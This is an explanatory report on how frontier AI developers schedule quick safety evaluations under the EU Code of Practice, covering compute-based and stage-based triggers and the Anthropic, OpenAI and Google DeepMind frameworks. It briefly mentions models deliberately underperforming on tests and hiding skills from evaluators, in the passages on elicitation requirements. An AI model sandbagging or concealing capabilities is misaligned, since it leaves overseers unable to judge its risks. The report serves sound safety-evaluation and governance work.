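# Trigger points for lighter-touch AI model evaluations: training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute and measured capability

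## What a trigger point is and what the EU Code of Practice requires

A trigger point is a condition that an AI developer sets in advance and at which it must evaluate its model. The condition can be a date, an amount of training compute, the end of a development stage, or a change in who may use the model. The evaluation is usually quick and often fully automated. Developers of the most capable models need trigger points because they cannot carry out a full risk assessment every time a model changes, and a model can change considerably between full assessments. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, made trigger points part of a regulatory scheme. Companies that sign its safety chapter choose their own trigger points and must describe and justify them.

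Thorough testing during training can take so long that the results describe an outdated model. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until its outputs improve. For a large model this can last months, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and yields one checkpoint a day, and on day 30 the developer gives the newest one to its evaluators for thorough testing. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives at least 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, as an appropriate period for most risks and evaluation methods. The results would arrive around day 58 and describe a model that is 28 checkpoints out of date. A second round started immediately would finish around day 86, when the run is almost over, and this counts only the model evaluations,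 which are one part of a full assessment. A script that gives the model a fixed set of questions or coding tasks and scores the answers may need only hours, so the developer could run it every week or even every day.

### Terms

Training usually has two parts: a long first run, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, and post-training, which is everything that comes after. Post-training includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in both parts. Inference compute is the computation the trained model uses when it answers a question or does a task. A model that runs for an hour before it answers uses far more inference compute than one that replies at once, though the two may have identical parameters.

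An affordance is something a model's setting enables it to do. Samwald and colleagues list access to tools, computing power and physical systems as affordances, along with the level of human oversight. The same model has more affordances if it can browse the internet and run code without review than if it can only write text in a chat window. A model's affordances depend largely on its scaffold, the software around it that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts. Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release.

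Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full capabilities, using better prompts, more tools, extra fine-tuning or more inference compute. A test score depends on both the model and this effort. If a model fails a hacking exercise without a tool for running code, testers learn little about how it would do with one.

Several of these quantities can change after training has ended. A developer can make a model more capable, or more dangerous, without changing its parameters, by letting it work for longer or connecting it to other systems. Tests that ended with training would miss these changes, which is why the Code's list of possible triggers extends well beyond training.

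### Two speeds of assessment

Before the Code, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals during training, so that they could spot warning signs while there was still time to change course. Regular intervals are the simplest kind of trigger. The Code extends this approach to the model's whole life and adds triggers based on conditions other than elapsed time.

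The Code's safety chapter consists of commitments divided into numbered measures. Under the first commitment, each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages what the Act calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. Measure 1.1, point (1), requires the Framework to describe and justify the trigger points "and their usage". A list of dates would therefore not be enough, because the company has to explain why it chose those points and how it uses them.

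Measure 1.2 then sets out two speeds. The fast one runs "continuously" along the entire lifecycle, and Samwald and colleagues break it down into four activities:

- lighter-touch model evaluations at appropriate trigger points;
- monitoring of the model once it is on the market;
- taking account of information about serious incidents;
- widening or deepening the assessment, or starting a full one, on the strength of what the other three have turned up.

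The slower process is the full assessment, which has four steps. The signatory identifies the systemic risks that stem from the model, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. A signatory must do this at least before it places the model on the market, and again under Measure 7.6 when certain later events undermine its earlier reasoning. It need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid.

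"Continuously" is an odd word for a procedure built on separate points. The likeliest reading is that the trigger points make the word checkable, since an inspector can ask whether the test due at a given point took place, while nobody can verify that a company has been continuously attentive.

The Code lists six kinds of condition for trigger points. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical and do not come from the Code.

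| Condition named in Measure 1.2 | What a trigger of this kind might look like |
|---|---|
| Time | Six weeks have passed since the last test |
| Training compute | The run has used twice as much compute as at the last test |
| Development stages | The first long training run ends and post-training begins |
| User access | Staff outside the research team get access to the model |
| Inference compute | The developer raises the limit on how long the model may work on one task |
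| Affordances | The model gets a browser, or permission to run code without review |

The Code introduces these six conditions with "e.g." and joins the last two with "and/or", so a signatory may use one of them, combine several or define a trigger in some other way. The only standard is that the points be "appropriate", which the glossary of Samwald and colleagues explains as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The Code sets no maximum interval in weeks, no step in compute and no minimum number of tests. Companies choose those numbers themselves, which makes the justification they must give under Measure 1.1 very important. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, has published an example framework that companies can use as a starting point, with trigger points for both lighter-touch and full evaluations.

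The main reader of the justification is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signatories must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and they give the Office unredacted access to it within five business days of doing so. They then reassess it at least every 12 months. They publish a summary only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny. People outside the AI Office may therefore be unable to tell whether a company's schedule is careful or thin.

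### What the lighter tests may leave out

Measure 1.2 frees lighter-touch evaluations from Appendix 3 of the chapter, which sets the standard for model evaluations in a full assessment. It is a demanding standard, and the exemption is what makes a quick test possible at all. Under Appendix 3, as Samwald and colleagues wrote it, signatories have to:

- run evaluations that are valid within the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible by others;
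- use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, to reduce the risk that the test understates the model or that the model deliberately underperforms, and match both the skill of the relevant misusers and the tools the model will have in use;
- test whether the safeguards work, including against people who try to break them;
- staff the work with qualified evaluators (a doctorate or three years in the field are among the indicative qualifications) and give them enough time, compute and access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards;
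- bring in independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for cases where an early search finds nobody suitable.

A lighter-touch test may drop any or all of this. Dropping elicitation probably affects the results most. A model tested with plain prompts and no tools tends to score below what it can reach, so a low score is weak evidence that it lacks a capability. A high score is more informative because the model did produce the answers, though the score can mislead if the test questions leaked into the training data. Lighter-touch tests are therefore better for detecting a possible capability than for ruling one out. Measure 1.2 fits this use, since the results can trigger a full assessment, but reassuring results do not remove the need for one before release.

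The exemption covers only Appendix 3. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of the model evaluations they conduct under the chapter, with the results, and show it to the AI Office on request. On a plain reading, this includes lighter-touch evaluations, so a company that tested at every trigger point should be able to prove that it did.

The "light-weight benchmarks" in Appendix 2 are different from the lighter-touch evaluations run at trigger points, though both are short tests. Samwald and colleagues let a signatory rely partly on these benchmarks to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which relaxes the signatory's duties. The signatory has to run the benchmarks to the standard of a full assessment, because the exemption for lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points does not cover them.

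### Where measured capability comes in

None of the six examples uses measured capability as a trigger. The omission makes sense because a developer can find out that a model has reached a certain skill only by testing it. A trigger such as "test when the model becomes able to do X" therefore requires an earlier test, which needs its own trigger. Triggers based on compute or dates avoid this problem because the developer can track both without testing the model.

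The Code uses compute, time, development stage and user access to set when a developer checks a model. Capability matters after that, when the developer decides how much further to assess the model. Under point (1)(d) of Measure 1.2, the fourth activity in the list above, the signatory uses the results of light tests, monitoring and incidents to decide whether to broaden the assessment or begin a full one. Capability is also central to deciding whether a risk is acceptable, because the Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities.

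The Code sets no score at which a light test must lead to a full one. But because the six conditions are only examples, a signatory could use a capability result as a trigger in its schedule, for instance by testing more often once a model passes a certain score.

### Trigger points and the 10^25 FLOP threshold

Under the AI Act, the EU regulation that the Code supplements, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. This presumption brings the model under the rules for systemic risk. The threshold is not a trigger point, because it determines only whether those rules cover a model, not when anyone must test it.

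Suppose the 90-day run from the earlier example will use 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total, at an even pace. It passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold on the second day, after 2% of the work. The legal consequence follows once, so the threshold doesn't help the developer decide when to evaluate during the remaining 88 days. Trigger points, by contrast, recur, and the developer sets them for its own model. It can revise them when it updates its Framework, whereas changing the threshold, which lawmakers set for everyone, takes an official act.

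The threshold also becomes outdated as more models exceed it. CSET counted GPT-4, a model from 2023, among those above it. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter raised the problem on the day of publication, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, let providers contest the presumption quickly, or explore thresholds based on capability. These proposals concern which companies have to follow the rules. Changing the threshold could free a company from needing trigger points, but it would not move the trigger points of a company that remained covered.

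### Legal status, signatories and enforcement

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, it adds no obligations to those in the AI Act and gives providers one way to show that they meet the Act's obligations. The Act requires, in general terms, that providers of models with systemic risk evaluate those models and assess and mitigate the risks. The phrase "trigger point" and the list of six conditions come from the Code. A provider that has not signed the Code does not have to use trigger points, but it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. Such a provider can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

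Signing the Code gives less certain protection than some accounts imply. CSET described the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence as proof of compliance, but Samwald and colleagues write in the Code itself that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The practical advantage is that the Commission focuses its supervision of signatories on whether they do what the Code describes. A signatory whose Framework lacks justified trigger points therefore has a visible gap in an area the Commission has said it will check. Signatories can also withdraw at any time.

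In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, is not listed. The list overstates how many companies must set trigger points, because the safety chapter is optional for firms that have no model with systemic risk, and many of the smaller signatories may have none.

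The rules took effect in August 2025, and for the first year the Commission treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, called this remark new in connection with specific incidents.

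The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set dealt with safety and security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

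## Triggers set by training compute

A developer that uses training compute as a trigger tests its model each time the compute has grown by a chosen factor, k. With k = 2, it tests the model at every doubling. Developers use a factor rather than a fixed amount because the same amount of extra compute matters less as training goes on. For a model that has used 10^25 FLOP, another 10^25 doubles the total and will probably improve the model visibly. For a model that has used 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the same addition is a 2.5% increase, and tests before and after it would likely give the same result.

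Raw training compute is easy to count. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying by the number of chips and correcting for the time they spend below full speed gives the total. Developers can also calculate the figure beforehand from the model's design and the amount of training data, and they usually do because a large run costs millions of dollars. A developer could therefore schedule every compute-triggered evaluation before training starts.

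However, raw compute does not account for better methods. If researchers find a way to reach the same performance with a third of the compute, a training run that uses as much compute as before will produce a more capable model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI therefore stated their rules in effective compute, which adjusts for such improvements.

### How developers estimate effective compute

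Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines the term by comparison with an older model, the baseline. An increase by a factor K means that the new model, straight after its long first training run, has improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline would have improved with K times its training compute. An estimate could proceed like this:

1. The developer chooses a baseline model and a measure of performance. The measure can be loss, which is the size of the model's errors when it predicts text, or a score on a set of tests.
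2. It trains several models of different sizes with the baseline's method and fits a curve that relates performance to compute.
3. It measures the new model, or a checkpoint of it, in the same way.
4. It reads off the curve how much compute the old method would have needed for that result, and divides by the compute of the baseline.

Suppose that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, an exponent chosen only for illustration. Doubling compute then lowers loss by 3.4%, a fourfold increase lowers it by 6.7% and a sixfold increase by 8.6%. To find the equivalent increase in compute, K, from a drop in loss, the developer divides the baseline's loss by the checkpoint's and raises the result to the 20th power. A checkpoint with a loss 10% below the baseline's has K = 8.2. If it used only three times the baseline's raw compute, better methods account for the remaining factor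 of about 2.7.

By the same arithmetic, a 1% error in the measured loss changes the estimate of K by about 22%. That wouldn't matter much for a sixfold rule, but it could move a twofold trigger by several days in a long training run.

The choice of performance measure probably matters more than errors of this kind. Heim and Koessler point out that loss changes smoothly with compute and is easy to measure, but may be a poor indicator of what a model can do in the world. Scores on capability tests are closer to what matters for risk, but can rise suddenly and are easier to manipulate. A developer that picked a test on which its models improve slowly would get a low K and a late trigger. Anthropic planned to compromise by tracking a weighted mix of datasets from fields relevant to its danger levels, such as coding and science, throughout the first training run. It called the method an open research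 question and kept the option of replacing the metric.

Effective compute therefore falls between compute and capability as a trigger. It depends on earlier tests, though less than a capability trigger does, because the developer must keep measuring the model to know when K has reached the chosen multiple. If the measure is loss, this takes almost no extra work. If it is a set of automated tests, the measuring is itself a light evaluation that runs on some other schedule.

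### Where the count starts and what follows

Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, the company would "routinely" make a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that description if its effective compute had increased at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for getting more out of a model had accumulated. Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of those techniques. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

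Counting from the last fully assessed model prevents small increases in compute from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, then trains model B with three times A's effective compute and model C with three times B's. If the developer compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, neither would reach the fourfold threshold, and it could keep taking steps of that size without ever having to assess a model again. Compared with A, however, C has nine times the effective compute, which is well over the threshold.

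Below the multiple, Anthropic required no further testing. Above it, the comprehensive assessment had four parts. Staff had to:

- map the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause harm;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- try to draw those skills out with the resources of a realistic attacker, on a version without the safety training that might hide them;
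- forecast informally how far more training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round.

Anthropic wanted to finish the tests and make the decision "within about a month" of the model's reaching the multiple. If it could show that the model was well below the danger levels, it would keep its existing safeguards. Otherwise, it would treat the model as having crossed a danger level and strengthen its safeguards. If a model was just below a danger level, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

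In the EU Code's terms, Anthropic's compute multiple triggered something close to a full assessment, and the automated measurement that came before it was the light test. A company that signs the Code can use a smaller multiple to trigger a light test.

### How many triggers a run produces

The number of triggers in a run depends on the effective compute of the last assessed model (C_start), the effective compute of the finished new model (C_end) and the step k:

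number of triggers = whole part of ( log(C_end / C_start) / log(k) )

The division gives the number of times C_start can grow by a factor of k before it passes C_end. Only complete steps trigger a test, so the developer rounds the result down.

If a developer's last assessed model used 10^25 FLOP and its new model will use 5 × 10^26, training compute rises fiftyfold. A twofold rule then gives five triggers, because 50 is about 2^5.64. Fourfold and sixfold rules each give two, because 50 is about 4^2.82 and 6^2.18. If training methods have also become three times as efficient since the last model, effective compute rises 150-fold, and the twofold, fourfold and sixfold rules give seven, three and two triggers.

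The dates are more informative than the counts. The table assumes a 100-day run at a constant 5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, with the efficiency gain applying equally throughout. Dates are rounded to whole days.

| Step | Efficiency gain | Triggers | Days on which they fall | Longest stretch without a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | None | 5 | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 36 days |
| Twofold | Threefold | 7 | 1, 3, 5, 11, 21, 43, 85 | 43 days |
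| Fourfold | None | 2 | 8, 32 | 68 days |
| Fourfold | Threefold | 3 | 3, 11, 43 | 57 days |
| Sixfold | None | 2 | 12, 72 | 60 days |
| Sixfold | Threefold | 2 | 4, 24 | 76 days |

The triggers get further apart as training proceeds. This happens in any run at constant speed, because the last doubling of compute takes half the run. In a 100-day run, the last doubling takes 50 days, the last fourfold increase takes 75 and the last sixfold increase about 83. The longest gaps between triggers therefore tend to fall when the model is most capable.

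How much this matters depends on what the developer worries about. If capability grows by the same amount with each doubling of compute, the model changes no more in the last 50 days than it did between day 25 and day 50, so testing once per doubling means testing after equal gains in capability. But the same gain is more dangerous close to a danger level than far below it, and staff may already be using late checkpoints for their own work. Testing at equal increments of compute would space the tests evenly in time. A test every 5 × 10^25 FLOP would happen every ten days, though the last one would follow only an 11% increase in compute.

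In the last row of the table, an efficiency gain makes the model stronger, yet the sixfold rule still triggers only two tests, and the second moves from day 72 to day 24. The model's effective compute then grows by a further factor of 4.2 without reaching another trigger. This happens because the number of tests is rounded down to a whole number. Under any multiple k, a model can finish training just short of the next trigger, leaving growth of almost a factor of k untested. A developer can close this gap by also testing at the end of the run, however many tests the rule has triggered.

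The early triggers, by contrast, come too close together for long assessments. Under the fourfold rule without an efficiency gain, the first falls on day 8 and the second on day 32. A month-long assessment started at the first trigger would finish around day 38, when the model has used almost five times as much compute as the version assessed. Small multiples are therefore better suited to light tests.

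### The rise and withdrawal of the company multiples

The three companies announced their rules between 2023 and 2024, and none of the rules seems to have survived in its original form.

OpenAI chose the smallest step in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, gives the interval as at least every twofold increase in effective training compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's promise to test "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". The tests were demanding. OpenAI intended to look for the "worst known case" by testing versions it had fine-tuned for a particular misuse, and to evaluate the model both with and without its safeguards. In the example run above, OpenAI would have had to complete three such rounds in the first 16 days, which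 seems too fast for any team.

OpenAI later revised the framework and appears to have dropped the fixed multiple. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the revision, offers a likely reason. Advances in reasoning had allowed the company to improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", so it wanted evaluations that it could scale up and run more frequently. If a model improves without a major run, its training compute hardly changes, so a rule that requires evaluations only when compute doubles would trigger them too late or never.

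Google DeepMind set the largest compute interval between evaluations. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024), the company said it was "aiming" to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. It paired this wide interval with a safety buffer, requiring early warning tests to trigger while a model was still far enough below a dangerous level that it wouldn't get there before the next round. A developer that tests less often needs a lower warning threshold.

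Google DeepMind wanted the framework in operation by early 2025, but the second version, issued on 4 February 2025, dropped the sixfold rule. The rule may therefore never have governed a complete training run, though Google could have applied it internally before the deadline. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. It could test more often, or move the warning line, if progress made the buffer too small. The document's section on evaluation doesn't explain why Google dropped the rule.

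Anthropic's rule lasted longest. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised periodic tests for warning signs during training. Heim and Koessler list that version among the policies that used effective compute to select checkpoints. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect in October 2024 and contained the fourfold step in the form described above.

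When Anthropic released that second version, it reviewed how well it had followed the first. It published the results on a page that also records every later change (Anthropic, 2026). Under the first policy, testing was supposed to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would still be below the danger level after sixfold scaling. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this buffer. It explained that it couldn't make such predictions confidently with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It thought the risk was small as long as capabilities rose smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The review also found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. To avoid rushed work, Anthropic lengthened its calendar interval for testing from three months to six.

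The calendar limits in these policies probably mattered more than they appeared to. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, and without better methods, a company would reach a fourfold trigger once a year and a sixfold trigger after about 15 months, so Anthropic's six-month limit would come first. Even if methods also became three times as efficient every year, effective compute would take nearly seven months to grow fourfold. The compute multiple mainly mattered during a long training run, or when a company made an unusually large jump from one model to the next.

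Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy rests on published Risk Reports, and the fourfold rule seems to have gone with the old assessment procedure. The contents of the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include a section on the scope and timing of those reports but none on a preliminary assessment. One likely motive is that Anthropic by then found it harder to decide what to conclude from tests than when to run them, and a multiple helps only with the timing. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company posted its conclusion that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the necessary judgments were more subjective than it liked.

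### How well compute predicts capability

Training compute's link to loss has the strongest evidence. Studies since 2020 have found regular relationships between the two, known as scaling laws, so a developer can fit a curve to small models and extend it to larger ones. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so the uncertainty grows at each step, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk."

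The link between loss and capabilities is the most disputed. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling, although on some of these tasks even larger models improved again. On other tasks, performance stayed near zero over a wide range of compute and then rose abruptly. If dangerous skills also emerge abruptly, a developer could test at one trigger, find none, and have a dangerous model well before the next trigger.

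Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. Heim and Koessler attribute at least some of them to measurement, since many tests count only an exactly correct final answer. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task about 12% of the time, and at 95% about 36% of the time. Someone who looks only at completed tasks would see a sudden jump, even though the model's skill at each step improved gradually.

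This explanation is only partly reassuring for a developer who has to choose trigger points. An attacker also needs the whole task to succeed, so the jump in completed tasks is what matters for harm. But if the developer knows which individual steps to score, a light test can give a warning while the completion rate is still close to zero. Heim and Koessler accept that a gradual measure could in principle forecast a jump, but consider finding the right one a complex problem.

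Attempts to forecast specific capabilities had a poor record as of 2024, when they were judged "highly unreliable" because forecasters disagreed so much. Anthropic's trouble with the sixfold buffer independently supports this conclusion. In one respect it is stronger evidence, because Anthropic had full access to its models and their training data and still couldn't make the prediction with confidence. So compute seems to be a good guide to a model's general improvement but a poor guide to whether it has acquired a particular skill.

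#### Improvements that the count misses

A compute count that stops after the first long training run leaves a large gap because it omits post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the time, the fine-tuning behind such gains usually took about 1% of the compute of the first run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. A 1% rise in raw compute would not come near any trigger. In terms of effective compute, however, the low end of the estimate would exceed Anthropic's fourfold step, and the high end would be more than three times Google DeepMind's sixfold step.

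Switching to effective compute solves this only if the developer measures the model after post-training. Anthropic defined effective compute for pretrained models and planned to track it during pretraining, so it needed the separate six-month condition to cover everything after that.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the first training run toward regulatory thresholds. They argue that scaling laws are based on pretraining compute, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that recounting after every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. By contrast, one of the AI Act's recitals includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total. Heim and Koessler's reasoning makes sense for a threshold that decides which companies a law covers. It works less well for trigger points, which are meant to catch changes in a model, including those that use little compute.

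Their second argument is also weaker now that developers make large gains through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because the first training run accounts for less of what goes into a model. In the best-known example, outside estimates suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, though OpenAI doesn't publish the figures. If they are right, a developer measuring increases in raw training compute from GPT-4.5 would not have reached a trigger with GPT-5. Heim and Koessler wrote that the first training phase might become less decisive, but they expected any such change to be gradual and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. One case with uncertain numbers doesn't refute them. Models can also improve with more inference compute, which isn't included in any count of training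 compute.

#### Uncertainty about better methods

Calculating effective compute also requires an estimate of how much training methods have improved, but Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on algorithmic efficiency in AI. Researchers had not agreed on which measure of performance to use or when in a model's life to apply it.

The trigger-count formula shows how such disagreement affects testing. Suppose raw compute grows fiftyfold, as in the earlier example. If one team believes that methods have become twice as efficient since the last model, and another believes six times, the first calculates effective growth of 100 and the second 300. They would schedule six and eight tests under a twofold rule, three and four under a fourfold rule, and two and three under a sixfold rule. These differences of one or two tests are tolerable. The dates differ much more, since the second team reaches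 each trigger with a third of the raw compute that the first team needs. A careful developer would plan with the higher estimate, because an unnecessary light test uses few resources.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a trigger, but only for a narrow role. They list six useful properties. Training compute tracks risk to some degree, is easy to measure, and is hard to reduce without making the model worse. Developers know it before training and deployment, outsiders can verify it, and it rises with cost, so a compute trigger mostly affects companies with large budgets. Capability tests track risk more closely but lack most of the other properties. They take much more effort, can miss abilities that are present, and can't be run before the model exists.

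Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and that the results of that scrutiny should determine most of the safeguards. They add that requirements triggered by a crude measure should be cheap and provisional, and that a more precise measure can justify expensive and lasting ones.

The argument for using compute as a filter was developed for laws, but it suits trigger points for light tests at least as well. If compute triggers an automated test needlessly, the developer loses some hours of computing time. A needless month-long assessment or halt in training would be expensive. The argument is less helpful for the opposite error, in which a model becomes dangerous without triggering a test. A filter is only useful if it catches the risky models, and it may miss some because post-training can improve a model with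 little extra compute.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, raised the main objection in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, she questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They respond that her paper lacks nuance about the properties of compute and the function of thresholds, and that it misdescribes the regulations that already use them. But they concede much of her criticism of compute as a proxy, and cite her when they call it crude.

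Her point about obsolescence applies mainly to fixed thresholds such as 10^25 FLOP. A multiple is measured from the developer's last assessed model, so it moves with the technology. Her doubt about compute as a proxy applies in full to multiples of raw compute, and somewhat less to multiples of effective compute, because effective compute already includes a measurement of performance. For a single dangerous skill, the doubt applies to both.

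*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by an expert group at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, takes a middle position. It calls thresholds for deciding which companies a policy covers "often imperfect but necessary tools", and mentions compute and the number of users as possible measures. It advises policymakers to state first what a threshold is for, and to make sure that they can later change the measure as well as the cutoff. The companies' experience supports keeping the measure changeable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to have replaced their whole approach within about two and a half years, rather than just adjusting the multiple.

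Training compute also reflects only one source of change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company adjusts the model or the software around it and users change their behaviour. Only some of these changes involve training, and few of those use enough compute to reach a multiple that would trigger an evaluation. The paper recommends combining periodic deep assessments with reviews after major events and continuous automated monitoring.

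For a company that signs the EU Code, the choice between raw and effective compute depends partly on what it can prove. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, because there is no standard way to measure it and outsiders would need confidential information to check a result. They consider it best suited to use inside companies. Raw compute is easier to verify, and cloud providers can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model. A signatory could therefore state its trigger points in raw compute, so that the AI Office can compare them with records of chip use, and allow for better training methods by setting a smaller increase between tests. For example, if it wants its first test no later than a sixfold rise in effective compute, and expects its methods to have become three times as efficient, it should test when raw compute reaches twice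 that of its last assessed model.

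## Triggers set by stages of training

A stage trigger makes a test due when the developer starts or finishes a particular part of training, however much compute it uses. It can therefore catch post-training gains that a compute count misses. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of evaluations as a common element of companies' policies, and gives "during training" as one example. That phrase could refer to the third week of a model's first training run or to a point months into post-training. The model needs different tests at those two points, and the developer can do different things with the results.

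### Before a large run

Before the first long training run, there is no model to test, so evaluators use substitutes, such as the previous model or small models trained with the planned method. They can test more directly before a reinforcement-learning run, because the starting model already exists.

Small substitutes work well for measures that change smoothly with scale, such as loss, and for checking the isolation and monitoring around the run. They can't show a skill that appears only at full size. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's guidelines from 28 September 2026, gives "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason safety arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation.

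A developer has the most options before a training run starts. It can postpone the run, make it smaller, change the training data or finish its security work first, and it has spent almost nothing on the run yet. If a concerning finding comes two months into the run, the developer has to weigh it against the money already spent on training.

OpenAI used this option in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it trained and evaluated on a smaller scale to see how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic delayed the first training phase of new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*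 (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, Anthropic said it decided this independently of any security incidents.

### Checkpoints in the first training run

During pre-training, the first long training run, the easiest thing to measure is how well a checkpoint predicts text. Developers often express this as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7.4 means the model is roughly as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely options. If loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, together with other evaluations, to set thresholds that all developers would share. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

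Evaluators can also give a checkpoint multiple-choice questions, or show it a few solved examples and let it continue the pattern. These methods work for testing factual knowledge, including knowledge of biology or computer security that would concern a safety team, but they work badly for tasks that require the model to act. A raw checkpoint continues text, so if an evaluator asks it to repair a program, it may write more repair requests instead. It hasn't learned to use tools or to stay with a task for hours, and it has no trained refusals to test. A low score on a hacking exercise at this stage is therefore very weak evidence about what the finished model can do.

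A developer can make the test more informative by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint until it follows instructions and can use basic tools. The test then estimates what the model will be able to do after post-training, though the estimate will be too low because the real post-training will be longer and better.

These results rarely justify stopping a run. More often they let the developer remove certain material from the remaining training data, better protect the model's parameters against theft, or book specialist evaluators for when the model will be ready to examine.

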